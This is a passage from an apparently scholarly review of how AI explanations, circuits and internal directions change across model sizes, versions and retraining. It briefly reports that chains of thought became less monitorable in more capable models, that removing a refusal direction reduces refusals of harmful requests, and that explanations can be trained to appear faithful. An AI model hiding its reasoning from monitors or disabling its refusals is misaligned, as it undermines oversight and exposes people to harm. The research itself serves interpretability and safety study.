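The simulatability score depends on how accurate the predictor is without explanations. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 79.4% of answers correctly without them, and Qwen 3 32B predicted 65.0%. Explanations raised these figures by 4.8 and 11.9 points, respectively. Normalising by the initial error rate doesn't fully correct for this, since the gains still differ, at 23% and 34%. A team that replaces its predictor between two releases could therefore mistake the effect of the replacement for a change in faithfulness.

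The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen 3 models with a baseline where the predictor didn't see the model's original answer. The smallest model now had the largest gain. It gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing a single answer with its explanation helped the predictor a lot. The model's explanations probably don't mention this tendency, as faithful ones would.

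Some models are also harder to predict regardless of which model writes the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. These replacements gave a gain of 31.2% for the three largest Qwen 3 models but only 20.8% for all six. So at least part of the rise in Qwen 3 reflects how the models behave rather than how well they explain themselves.

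### Faithful explanations that disagree

Explanations can become more faithful without becoming more consistent across models. Two models could have the same phi-CCT even if entirely different words change their answers, and each could faithfully give a different reason for the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues found a case in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time there, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the question was changed to give the employee more years at the company and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors guessed right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

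On average, though, explanations from other model families worked nearly as well as a model's own. For the top three models in each family, a model's own explanations gave gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, and those from other families gave 28.0% to 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Its small size also shows that most of the gain comes from information another model could have written about the same case. Explanations from other models may help partly because predictors expect too many changes. Without an explanation, predictors wrongly predicted a changed answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%.

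The same substitution could measure consistency between two sizes or versions. A tester would predict the new version's answers using its own explanations, the old version's, and an unrelated model's. The test would include only questions to which all three models gave the same answer. If the old version's explanations work no better than the unrelated model's, the two versions' explanations share little beyond what any model would say.

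### From one version to the next

Developers rarely publish the intermediate stages of a model, but the Olmo 3 family is an exception. Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability at each stage. The gain stayed flat or fell before the model learned to act as an assistant, then mostly rose, reaching 34.3% in the final 32B reasoning model. The models without extended reasoning start from a checkpoint they share with the reasoning models, but their first round of separate training lowered the gain.

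Small differences between versions may be noise. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the instructions for Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, without changing the task, the gain varied between 26.3% and 29.9%. The gain also depends on which text the predictor reads. For the Qwen 3 models, it was higher with the explanation in the reply than with the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. This may be because the chains were longer, averaging 722 words compared with 135 for the explanations.

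A chain of thought can also be causally faithful, which one can test by changing a step. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had 25 open models track four letters in four boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Suppose a model correctly writes B, A, C, D, and Xin changes this to C, A, B, D. The next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the written line continues with C, A, D, B, and one that ignores it continues with B, A, D, C.

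Qwen 3 models followed the altered line through to the final answer in 16% to 18% of cases at 0.6B and in 97% to 100% at 14B. To separate reliance from skill, Xin also looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been right up to that line. This comparison includes a version change, from the pretrained model to the one that developers trained further for use:

| Qwen 3 size | Own steps correct, before → after further training | Altered line followed when own steps were correct |
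|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.39 → 0.44 |
| 1.7B | 0.53 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.86 |
| 4B | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| 8B | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| 14B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 1.00 |

From 4B upwards, further training changed reliance by less than 0.03. The large increase at 1.7B came with a large increase in skill. Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more even when correctness is held fixed. The data don't support a claim this strong, because a model that accepts the altered line and then makes a mistake later also counts as not following it. No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of cases, so even the small models rarely ignored the written line in favour of the right answer, and mostly made mistakes instead.

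The task also required written steps. Without them, the capable models were right about 4% of the time on problems with four or more swaps, which is chance. Lanham and colleagues, in 2023 work that Xin cites, reported that larger models depend less on their written steps on many ordinary tasks. Those models may be able to reach the answer without writing anything down.

A chain of thought can leave out an influence that a reader would want to know about, even when the answer depends on the chain. Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if an observer can detect such influences by reading it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than before. Xin also cites MonitorBench, a benchmark on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Monitorability on the benchmark was higher when the deciding factors shaped the intermediate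 steps and not just the final answer.

Developers can also train a new version to score well on explanations, which makes comparisons with the old one harder to interpret. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé worked with models that detect fake reviews, which might give "a lot of positive language" as a reason to call one review fake and another genuine. They trained three models to produce explanations that support their own answer more than the opposite answer, and their measure of this support rose by between 43% and 292%. They tested faithfulness by training a student model on the answers and explanations and checking how well it predicted new answers. That score improved by only 1.5% to 9.7%.

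## Internal mechanisms across model sizes and training stages

Researchers often compare how two models compute their answers by looking for each model's circuit, the parts and connections that produce its answers on one task. The parts are usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Every part adds its output to a running total that all later parts take as input, so any part can influence any later one. Each such link is called an edge.

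### Finding a circuit and testing it

Circuit discovery needs pairs of prompts. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the normal prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right continuation is "John". To test a candidate circuit, researchers run the model on the normal prompt but replace the signals on all edges outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the edges inside the circuit are enough to produce the behaviour.

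Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance:

1. They score every edge by how much the result would change if that edge carried its corrupted signal. Measuring this exactly takes one run per edge, and even the small model GPT-2 has 32,491 edges. They therefore use EAP-IG, which estimates all the scores from a few runs. It applies integrated gradients to edges, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.
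2. They rank the edges by absolute score and build circuits from the top of the ranking.
3. They search for the smallest circuit that passes, starting with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges.

Performance on IOI is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If this difference is 4 for the whole model, a circuit that keeps 80% of it must reach 3.2. Several later studies instead use a scale from 0 for the fully corrupted model to 1 for the full model:

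f = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) ÷ (m(full) − m(corrupted))

If the corrupted model has a difference of −4, a circuit with a difference of 2.4 already scores 6.4 ÷ 8 = 0.8. Two reported scores of 80% may therefore reflect quite different standards.

A circuit that passes can still be incomplete, because some heads only take over when others fail and may never get a high score. Tigges and colleagues say that nobody has a definitive way to check for completeness. A different circuit that shares few edges with the first may also pass.

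### The Pythia study

Tigges and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data in several sizes. Each size has 154 public checkpoints, spread over about 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for circuits in the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured only behaviour in the two larger ones, up to 12 billion. They used four simple tasks:

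| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. All but the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks. The specialised heads that the tasks rely on also appeared at similar times. Most models had induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on IOI.

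### Different heads, same algorithm

The heads that performed these functions kept changing during training, but performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in sequences such as weekdays, lost this function late in training as a head in a later layer gained it.

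To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained 160M model does IOI. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output instead. Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

They then measured how much each step mattered at other checkpoints. For example, they disabled the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every earlier head that could influence the name movers. They identified the heads again at each checkpoint by their function, so a different head could fill the same role. The ratios stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. In models from 160M to 2.8B, they were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The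 biggest difference between sizes was that the 160M model had no duplicate-token heads, which the other models used to detect the repeated name.

This is good evidence that the main steps survived. But at a ratio of 60%, the other 40% of the effect comes from other parts of the model, which may have changed. The study also tracked the algorithm only for IOI, using 70 prompts, and all the models came from one family. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more possible algorithms and may show less consistency.

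*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) later reported the same turnover of heads for subject–verb agreement in Pythia. In the 1B model, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about singular and plural early on, but by step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. In every model examined, the top three heads at step 2,000 differed from those at the end of training, although a few late-layer heads were responsible for most of the agreement behavior at both points.

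*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, start out as induction heads. It found no heads that changed in the other direction. An induction-head label assigned early in training may therefore be wrong for the final model. The mix of head types can be steadier than the roles of individual heads. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) found that during continued training on new facts, the proportions of different head types in the relevant circuits shifted at first and then settled.

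Whether the mechanism stayed the same depends on the level of description. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 copied the name for less than a tenth of training, but from the time the circuit formed, there were always some heads that copied the name and others that steered those heads away from the repeated one.

### Coarser is not always better

A more general description is more likely to hold for another version, but it may be less informative about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied this trade-off in five models on six tasks. For each task, Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by taking the top 10% of parts, and listed the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. In the median case, 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit was on the list when the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were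 individual MLP neurons.

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent largely because they contained the same MLP blocks for every task. Disabling the circuit for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task. Li and Subramani also found preliminary evidence that circuits of SAE features don't combine consistency with specificity either. Such circuits would also be affected by the variation in SAEs between seeds.

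The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that EAP-IG and another method found for the same task. Two versions of a model could therefore have overlapping circuits just because both need the same general-purpose MLP blocks. One control is to compare the old version's circuit for one task with the new version's circuit for an unrelated task. If that overlap is as high as the overlap between the two versions on the same task, the same-task overlap is weak evidence of how either version does the task.

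Circuit size also complicates comparisons. In the Pythia study, the average number of parts in a circuit correlated with model size at 0.60 to 0.90, depending on the task. With so few model sizes, a correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance. On a different task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the circuit's share of edges fell from about 30% in the 70M model to about 3% in the 1.4B model. These results are compatible, since the number of possible edges grows much faster than the number of parts. But two random circuits would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 if each contained 30% of the edges, and 0.015 if each contained 3%, so raw overlaps in a small model and a large one are not comparable.

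The larger models' circuits also matched the full models' output probabilities less closely. The KL divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 for an exact match, rose from about 0.25 in the 70M model to between 0.51 and 0.65 in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B circuits kept 83% to 94% of the full model's accuracy, however, so a circuit can preserve the top answer without closely matching the probabilities of the alternatives.

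### How much circuits differ within one model

Circuits for one task can differ even within a single model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by varying the prompts for each task. They tested 32 variants of four tasks on GPT-2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For indirect object identification (IOI), they changed the order of the names, added a third person or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

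Each variant's circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges. The average Jaccard overlap between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the type of variation. Since the circuits were of equal size, two variants shared between 46% and 80% of their edges. Two random sets of 5% would have an overlap of only 0.026. But circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of just 0.58.

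These figures provide a noise floor for comparing versions of the same architecture. If a team used different samples of prompts for an old version and a new one, and found that their circuits overlapped by 0.55, that would be close to what one unchanged model could produce. If the team also worded the prompts differently, even an overlap of 0.40 would be weak evidence of a change. Some variants overlapped by more than 0.58, so no single floor suits every task. A team should use the same prompts for both versions and measure the noise floor on the old one.

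Overlap also says little about whether a circuit works on other prompts. Rai and colleagues tested each variant's circuit on the prompts of another variant, and counted a failure only if the drop in faithfulness was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. Among 136 pairs of variants:

| Circuits that worked on the other variant | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 | 0.54 |
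| Only one | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 7 | 0.45 |

The median overlap was practically the same whether only one circuit or both worked on the other's variant. In one test, a prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the last box scored 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit found with questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on them. The last-box circuit also worked well on questions about the first box.

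One circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although circuits found on either task alone did poorly on the other. If a new model version uses a second mechanism for more of a team's test prompts, the circuit may change even though neither mechanism did. Running circuit discovery separately on each type of prompt would help detect this.

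### Comparing activations with CKA

Models of different sizes have different heads and edges, so circuit overlap doesn't apply to them directly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the models' activations on the same prompts. Let X have a row for each prompt and a column for each activation in the first model, and let Y be the same for the second. After subtracting each column's mean,

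CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the two models find the same pairs of prompts similar. The models can have different numbers of activations. With a single activation in each, CKA is just Pearson's r², and rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves it unchanged.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used CKA to compare the internal representations of 91 pairs of models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but produce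 answers in different ways.

However, neither number measures reasoning directly. Randomly initialised models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score doesn't require the models to have learned anything. The dividing point is also debatable, because a classifier may succeed by recognising that a problem is hard before the model has settled on any answer.

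CKA can also be misleadingly high or low. Suppose two models each have two uncorrelated activations. The first records the prompt's length, has a standard deviation of 3 and is the same in both models. The second determines the answer and has a standard deviation of 1, but is unrelated between the models. CKA is then 81 ÷ 82 = 0.99, because it gives more weight to activations that vary more. Suppose instead that both activations record the same things in both models, but their standard deviations are 3 and 1 in the first model and 1 and 3 in the second. CKA falls to 18 ÷ 82 = 0.22, even though rescaling each activation would make the two models' activations identical.

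The low scores in late layers might therefore reflect different reasoning, or similar information on different scales. Fitting a map between the models can help distinguish these possibilities.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

Some explanations consist of a single direction in a model's activations. The refusal direction, for example, is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes many chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them refuse fewer harmful ones. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such directions can be transferred between 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 110 ordered source-target pairs.

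For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target's. They used this map to convert the source's refusal direction, then added the result to the target's activations. Recovery is the effect of the converted direction as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction. For example, if the target's own direction raises refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 80%, and the converted one raises them to 60%, recovery is 75%. They also converted a direction that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, and a probe that separates positive from negative reviews.

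| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered | Gain in choosing correct answers recovered (ARC, TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16%, 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88%, 98% | 89.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66%, 15% | 57.5% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal, so the effect depends on the direction used. Including just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts in the map was enough to raise refusal recovery to 102%. With such prompts included, model size mattered little. A direction from a 1B Llama model worked as well in the 70B model as the 70B model's own direction.

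Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage, how much of a direction lies where the map's training data varies. Suppose a direction is (3, 4), which has length 5, but the training data varies only along the first axis. The map learns nothing about the second axis, so the coverage is about 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The map trained on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, a set of science questions, even though 600 of its training questions came from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a proposed answer, but the map was trained only on questions.

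Coverage may also explain why earlier attempts had mixed results, including one in which directions transferred between model families changed behaviour no more than random ones. But it makes the 102% weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. A map trained on both harmful and harmless prompts learns where the target model represents each kind, so the difference between the two mapped averages should be close to the target's own direction even if the models detect harmful prompts in different ways. The 54% is better evidence of a correspondence that goes beyond the task prompts, although its 95% interval is wide, from 37% to 70%.

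The success of the correctness direction is consistent with Usama and Chang, who also found that a classifier trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly, with 66% accuracy compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing that information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. Armstrong and colleagues used the transferred direction to score proposed answers without intervening on the target model, so the target had to contain the information but didn't have to use it. Their refusal experiment is a stronger test because they intervened on the target and its behaviour changed.

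### Transferring whole circuits

Researchers can also transfer a circuit from one model to another if they have a way to match the models' parts. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) take an importance score for each head and MLP block in a small model and multiply these scores by a matrix to get scores for the parts of a larger model. To train the matrix, they keep the parts with high scores close to their normal activations, push the rest towards their corrupted activations, and reward outputs that match the full model's. They also add a penalty to discourage keeping every part.

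They judge a circuit by its faithfulness averaged over all circuit sizes. The transfer worked best from Llama 3 1B to 3B:

| Source of the 3B model's circuit | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direct search in the 3B model | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
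| Transfer, matrix trained on the other five tasks | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Transfer with the small model's scores scrambled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Averaged over the six tasks, transfer scored 0.44 and direct search 0.38. Transfer's advantage comes entirely from the two arithmetic tasks, where direct search did no better than the random matrix. Over the other four tasks, direct search averaged 0.44 and transfer 0.41. The scrambled scores show that information from the small model helped, particularly in arithmetic and multiple choice. On ARC easy, however, the scrambled version reached 0.40, so transfer's score there probably comes largely from what the matrix had learned about which parts of the 3B model are generally important. Transfer was weaker between models further apart in size, and much weaker in the Qwen 2.5 family.

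A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same parts, so comparing them doesn't require a matrix. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors were closely related. Between the base and tuned versions, the important edges came from much the same layers, but the most important individual edges differed, and small circuits transferred less reliably.

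Armstrong and colleagues had more success using a linear map to transfer directions between base and instruction-tuned models. When they included task prompts in fitting the map, the transferred directions recovered 93% to 101% of the effect for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC. But they fitted a map for each pair of models, while Owusu and colleagues transferred the edges unchanged. Tuning could change which edges carry some information while leaving that information easy to find with a linear map.

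### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each comparison allows to differ between the models:

| Compared | Differences that don't lower the score |
|---|---|
| Individual heads or edges | None |
| Steps of an algorithm | Which heads carry out each step |
| Activations, by CKA | Rotation and overall scale |
| Directions, after a fitted map | Any linear change that the map's training data reveals |
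| Circuits, after a learned matrix | Which parts of the target match which parts of the source |

An update can change the highest-ranked edges in a circuit and still leave the algorithm and the refusal direction recognisable. An engineer who has edited one attention head to fix a fault needs more than this, because the fix depends on that head still doing the same job. But a researcher who wants to know whether the next model will also detect the repeated name in indirect object identification (IOI) can accept a change of heads. More flexible comparisons need stricter controls, because the fitting may produce part of the match. These include crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models at once.

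Studies disagree about how far the Pythia result extends. Tigges and colleagues suggest that small models can be informative about larger ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that three architectures with about 1 billion parameters used different circuits for tasks that combine several operations. It warns that, if this also holds at 70 billion parameters, researchers would have to search for circuits separately in each family. Basic circuits such as induction nevertheless formed early in all three, within the first 0.3% to 2% of training tokens. Simple operations may therefore recur widely even though models combine them differently, but the two studies used different tasks and architectures, and either difference could explain why their findings diverge.

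The finding that one task can involve several mechanisms more directly challenges the Pythia study, which looked for a single circuit per task. An average over 70 IOI prompts could stay steady even if the model changed how it handled some of them. Repeating the analysis for each type of prompt would show whether this happened. Retraining each model size with new seeds would show whether the heads change more from one checkpoint to the next than they differ between two finished runs.

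## Explanations after fine-tuning, retraining and data drift

Developers can update a model by training it further or by retraining it from scratch on newer data. Inputs also drift between updates, for example when customers change their habits or hospitals replace their scanners. Any of these changes can alter an explanation even when the predicted label stays the same.

### Three X-ray networks, two kinds of heat map

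Elangovan and Ting took three networks already trained to recognise everyday objects, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and fine-tuned them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the data) and the whole network for the next ten. They then compared heat maps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, when every network had an AUC above 0.99. Of the 3,354 test images, they kept the 2,430 that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so no change in a heat map could come from a corrected mistake.

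Elangovan and Ting used two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives each grid of activations one weight, as Grad-CAM does, but calculates it from higher-order gradients. LayerCAM gives every cell of every grid its own weight. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's heat maps from before and after fine-tuning overlapped most, with an IoU of 0.777, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201 and 0.519 for ResNet50V2. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the highest IoU (0.690), followed by InceptionV3 (0.643) and ResNet50V2 (0.383). Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method.

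They describe this as a "complete architectural reversal", but only the top two networks swap places. The results for each class show even less of a reversal:

| Class | Weight in the average | LayerCAM: DenseNet201, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833, 0.806 | 0.816, 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711, 0.774 | 0.677, 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617, 0.775 | 0.615, 0.688 |
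| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825, 0.720 | 0.818, 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695, 0.767 | 0.691, 0.725 |

In four of the five classes, all but pneumonia, the same network had the higher overlap with both methods. The averages swapped order mainly because InceptionV3's overlap fell so far on normal and COVID-19 images. The averages also give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 141 test images, determines over half of each average. In a paired comparison over all 2,430 images, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM was only 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible.

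The choice of score matters more here than the choice of method, because ranking the networks by Pearson correlation instead of IoU reverses their order with both methods. Anyone making a claim about stability therefore needs to name the score as well as the model and the method.

The study reports no retraining with new seeds, so it can't show how much of the change goes beyond ordinary training noise. Its very small p-values reflect the number of images, not the number of training runs. The three updates also differed in size. Before fine-tuning, InceptionV3 had an F1 score of 0.767, while the other two networks scored above 0.9. With only one network of each kind, the suggestion that DenseNet's dense connections stabilise its explanations is still a hypothesis, as Elangovan and Ting acknowledge.

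### Is one well-chosen method enough?

Elangovan and Ting want stability studies to use at least two explanation methods with different mathematics, and want medical device developers to name their explanation method when they apply for approval. They imagine a hospital that validates InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but shows radiologists Grad-CAM++ maps because of computing constraints. The model is the same, but the evidence of stability doesn't apply to the maps the radiologists see.

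Elangovan and Ting answer the objection that one method is enough if it suits the model and the task. They argue that there are no agreed criteria for choosing such a method, and that stability under one method may not carry over to another. The second point doesn't matter to a hospital whose software always shows Grad-CAM++ maps, because its radiologists need to know how stable those maps are. Elangovan and Ting also accept claims that are explicitly limited to one method, so the dispute is about claims that a *model* has stable explanations. A second method is a useful check on those claims, but two methods that use gradients from the same layer may share errors, and when they disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

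They also propose scoring models in benchmarks by their average stability across methods minus the variance between methods. With equal weights, they report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. Applying the formula to the averages above gives 0.69 and 0.71, so InceptionV3 would rank higher. Its IoU differs by 0.134 between the two methods, but the resulting variance is only 0.0045, which is too small to affect the ranking. Reporting each model's lowest IoU across methods would be simpler and would penalise dependence on the method more.

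### Old explanations for a retrained fraud detector

A bank that retrains its fraud detector may still have explanations on file from the old one. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested how well such explanations fit the new model. The detector was an isolation forest, whose trees repeatedly split transactions at random. It flags transactions that end up alone after few splits, and its training uses no fraud labels. The explainer, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down each tree and credits the feature used at each split, giving more credit when the split leaves the transaction with far fewer others.

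Ozechi trained the original forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows. To test an explanation, he replaced its top five features with their typical values and measured how much the anomaly score changed. On the retrained forests, replacing the old explanations' features changed the score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the new explanations' features. The old explanations were still informative, since replacing their features had about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing five random features.

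However, the 72% to 77% compares two small effects, because even a new explanation's top five features account for little of the whole decision. In the original forest, the top five of 376 features held only about 18% of the total importance. In the retrained forests, replacing the top five features changed the anomaly score by about 4% when they came from new explanations and 3% when they came from old ones.

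The gap between old and new explanations may not come from drift. It was 25% in the first window and 28% in the last, with no clear trend, although the inputs had drifted further by then. Two isolation forests trained on the same data also differ, because their splits are random. If explanations transferred between two such forests also kept about 75% of the effect, drift would explain none of the gap, but Ozechi doesn't report this comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about the retraining. Its methods section describes forests trained on one window each, but the ratios come from forests retrained on all the data up to that window.

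Ozechi interprets the results as the effect of input drift without concept drift (a change in how the inputs relate to fraud). Between 54% and 70% of the features had significantly different distributions in the later windows. A separate random forest, trained on the fraud labels, showed no significant loss of performance. But the original isolation forest's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its PR-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks frauds above other transactions, fell by 46%.

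These findings are compatible. An isolation forest flags unusual transactions, so it will do worse if frauds become less unusual, even if the same features still indicate fraud. The original forest's age can't be the whole reason it did worse, because a forest trained on the fourth window also did worse on that window than on the first. The newer forest's explanations had 5.6% less effect on its own scores in the fourth window than in the first, so the similar decline for the original forest (9.1%) isn't clear evidence that explanations age.

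The evidence against concept drift is still limited. Besides the random forest, Ozechi tested whether the fraud label helps a classifier tell old transactions from new ones. Fraud rates were below 5%, so the label could help in only a few cases, even if fraud patterns had changed considerably.

Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every update when they must describe current decisions. This is sensible whatever caused the gap, but it can take a lot of computation for millions of customers. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Braun and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find outdated attributions without recomputing them. With methods such as SHAP, an input's attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline. If this difference changes, at least one of the attributions must have changed too.

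Attributions can also change when the output doesn't. For the input (1, 1), the earlier example models 2a + b and a + 2b both output 3, but their attributions are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The check would miss this change, so passing it doesn't show that an old explanation is still correct.

### Training choices that keep explanations stable

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that low income was the main reason for refusing a loan. If the next version relies mostly on credit history, a pay rise may no longer help. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how training choices affect such changes. Their theory uses gradients as the explanations and has two steps:

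‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d ÷ γ) + C

average change in gradients ≤ M × ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning on the shifted data, and d is the distance between the two datasets when their examples are paired as closely as possible. L measures how sharply the model responds to its inputs, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. C is a small constant, and M measures how sensitive the gradients are to the parameters. Making d four times as large doubles the square-root term, and making γ 100 times as large divides it by 10. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound on M is provably lower when the activation function has less curvature.

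The proof assumes that training has a single best solution, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Meyer and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict which choices should help. They tested the predictions on networks with five layers, including some trained on health data for different countries. The old version used data from before 2012, and the new one used all years. Less curvature here meant replacing the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, with softplus, a rounded version that gets smoother as β decreases. After retraining from scratch, the average distances between gradients were:

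| Activation function | Weight decay | Distance between old and new gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.001 | 0.076 |

The 0.003 is probably less impressive than it looks. Strong weight decay tends to shrink the gradients, and two sets of tiny gradients are close together even if they rank the features differently. But the benefit isn't just a result of smaller gradients, because weight decay and lower curvature also improved agreement on the top five features and their signs, which doesn't depend on scale.

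Fine-tuning changed the parameters much less than retraining from scratch (a distance of 1.53 compared with 3.50, for ReLU with weight decay of 0.001). It also changed the explanations less, but by a narrower margin (0.122 compared with 0.150). Retraining started from the same initial weights as the old model, so changing the seed as well should produce larger changes.

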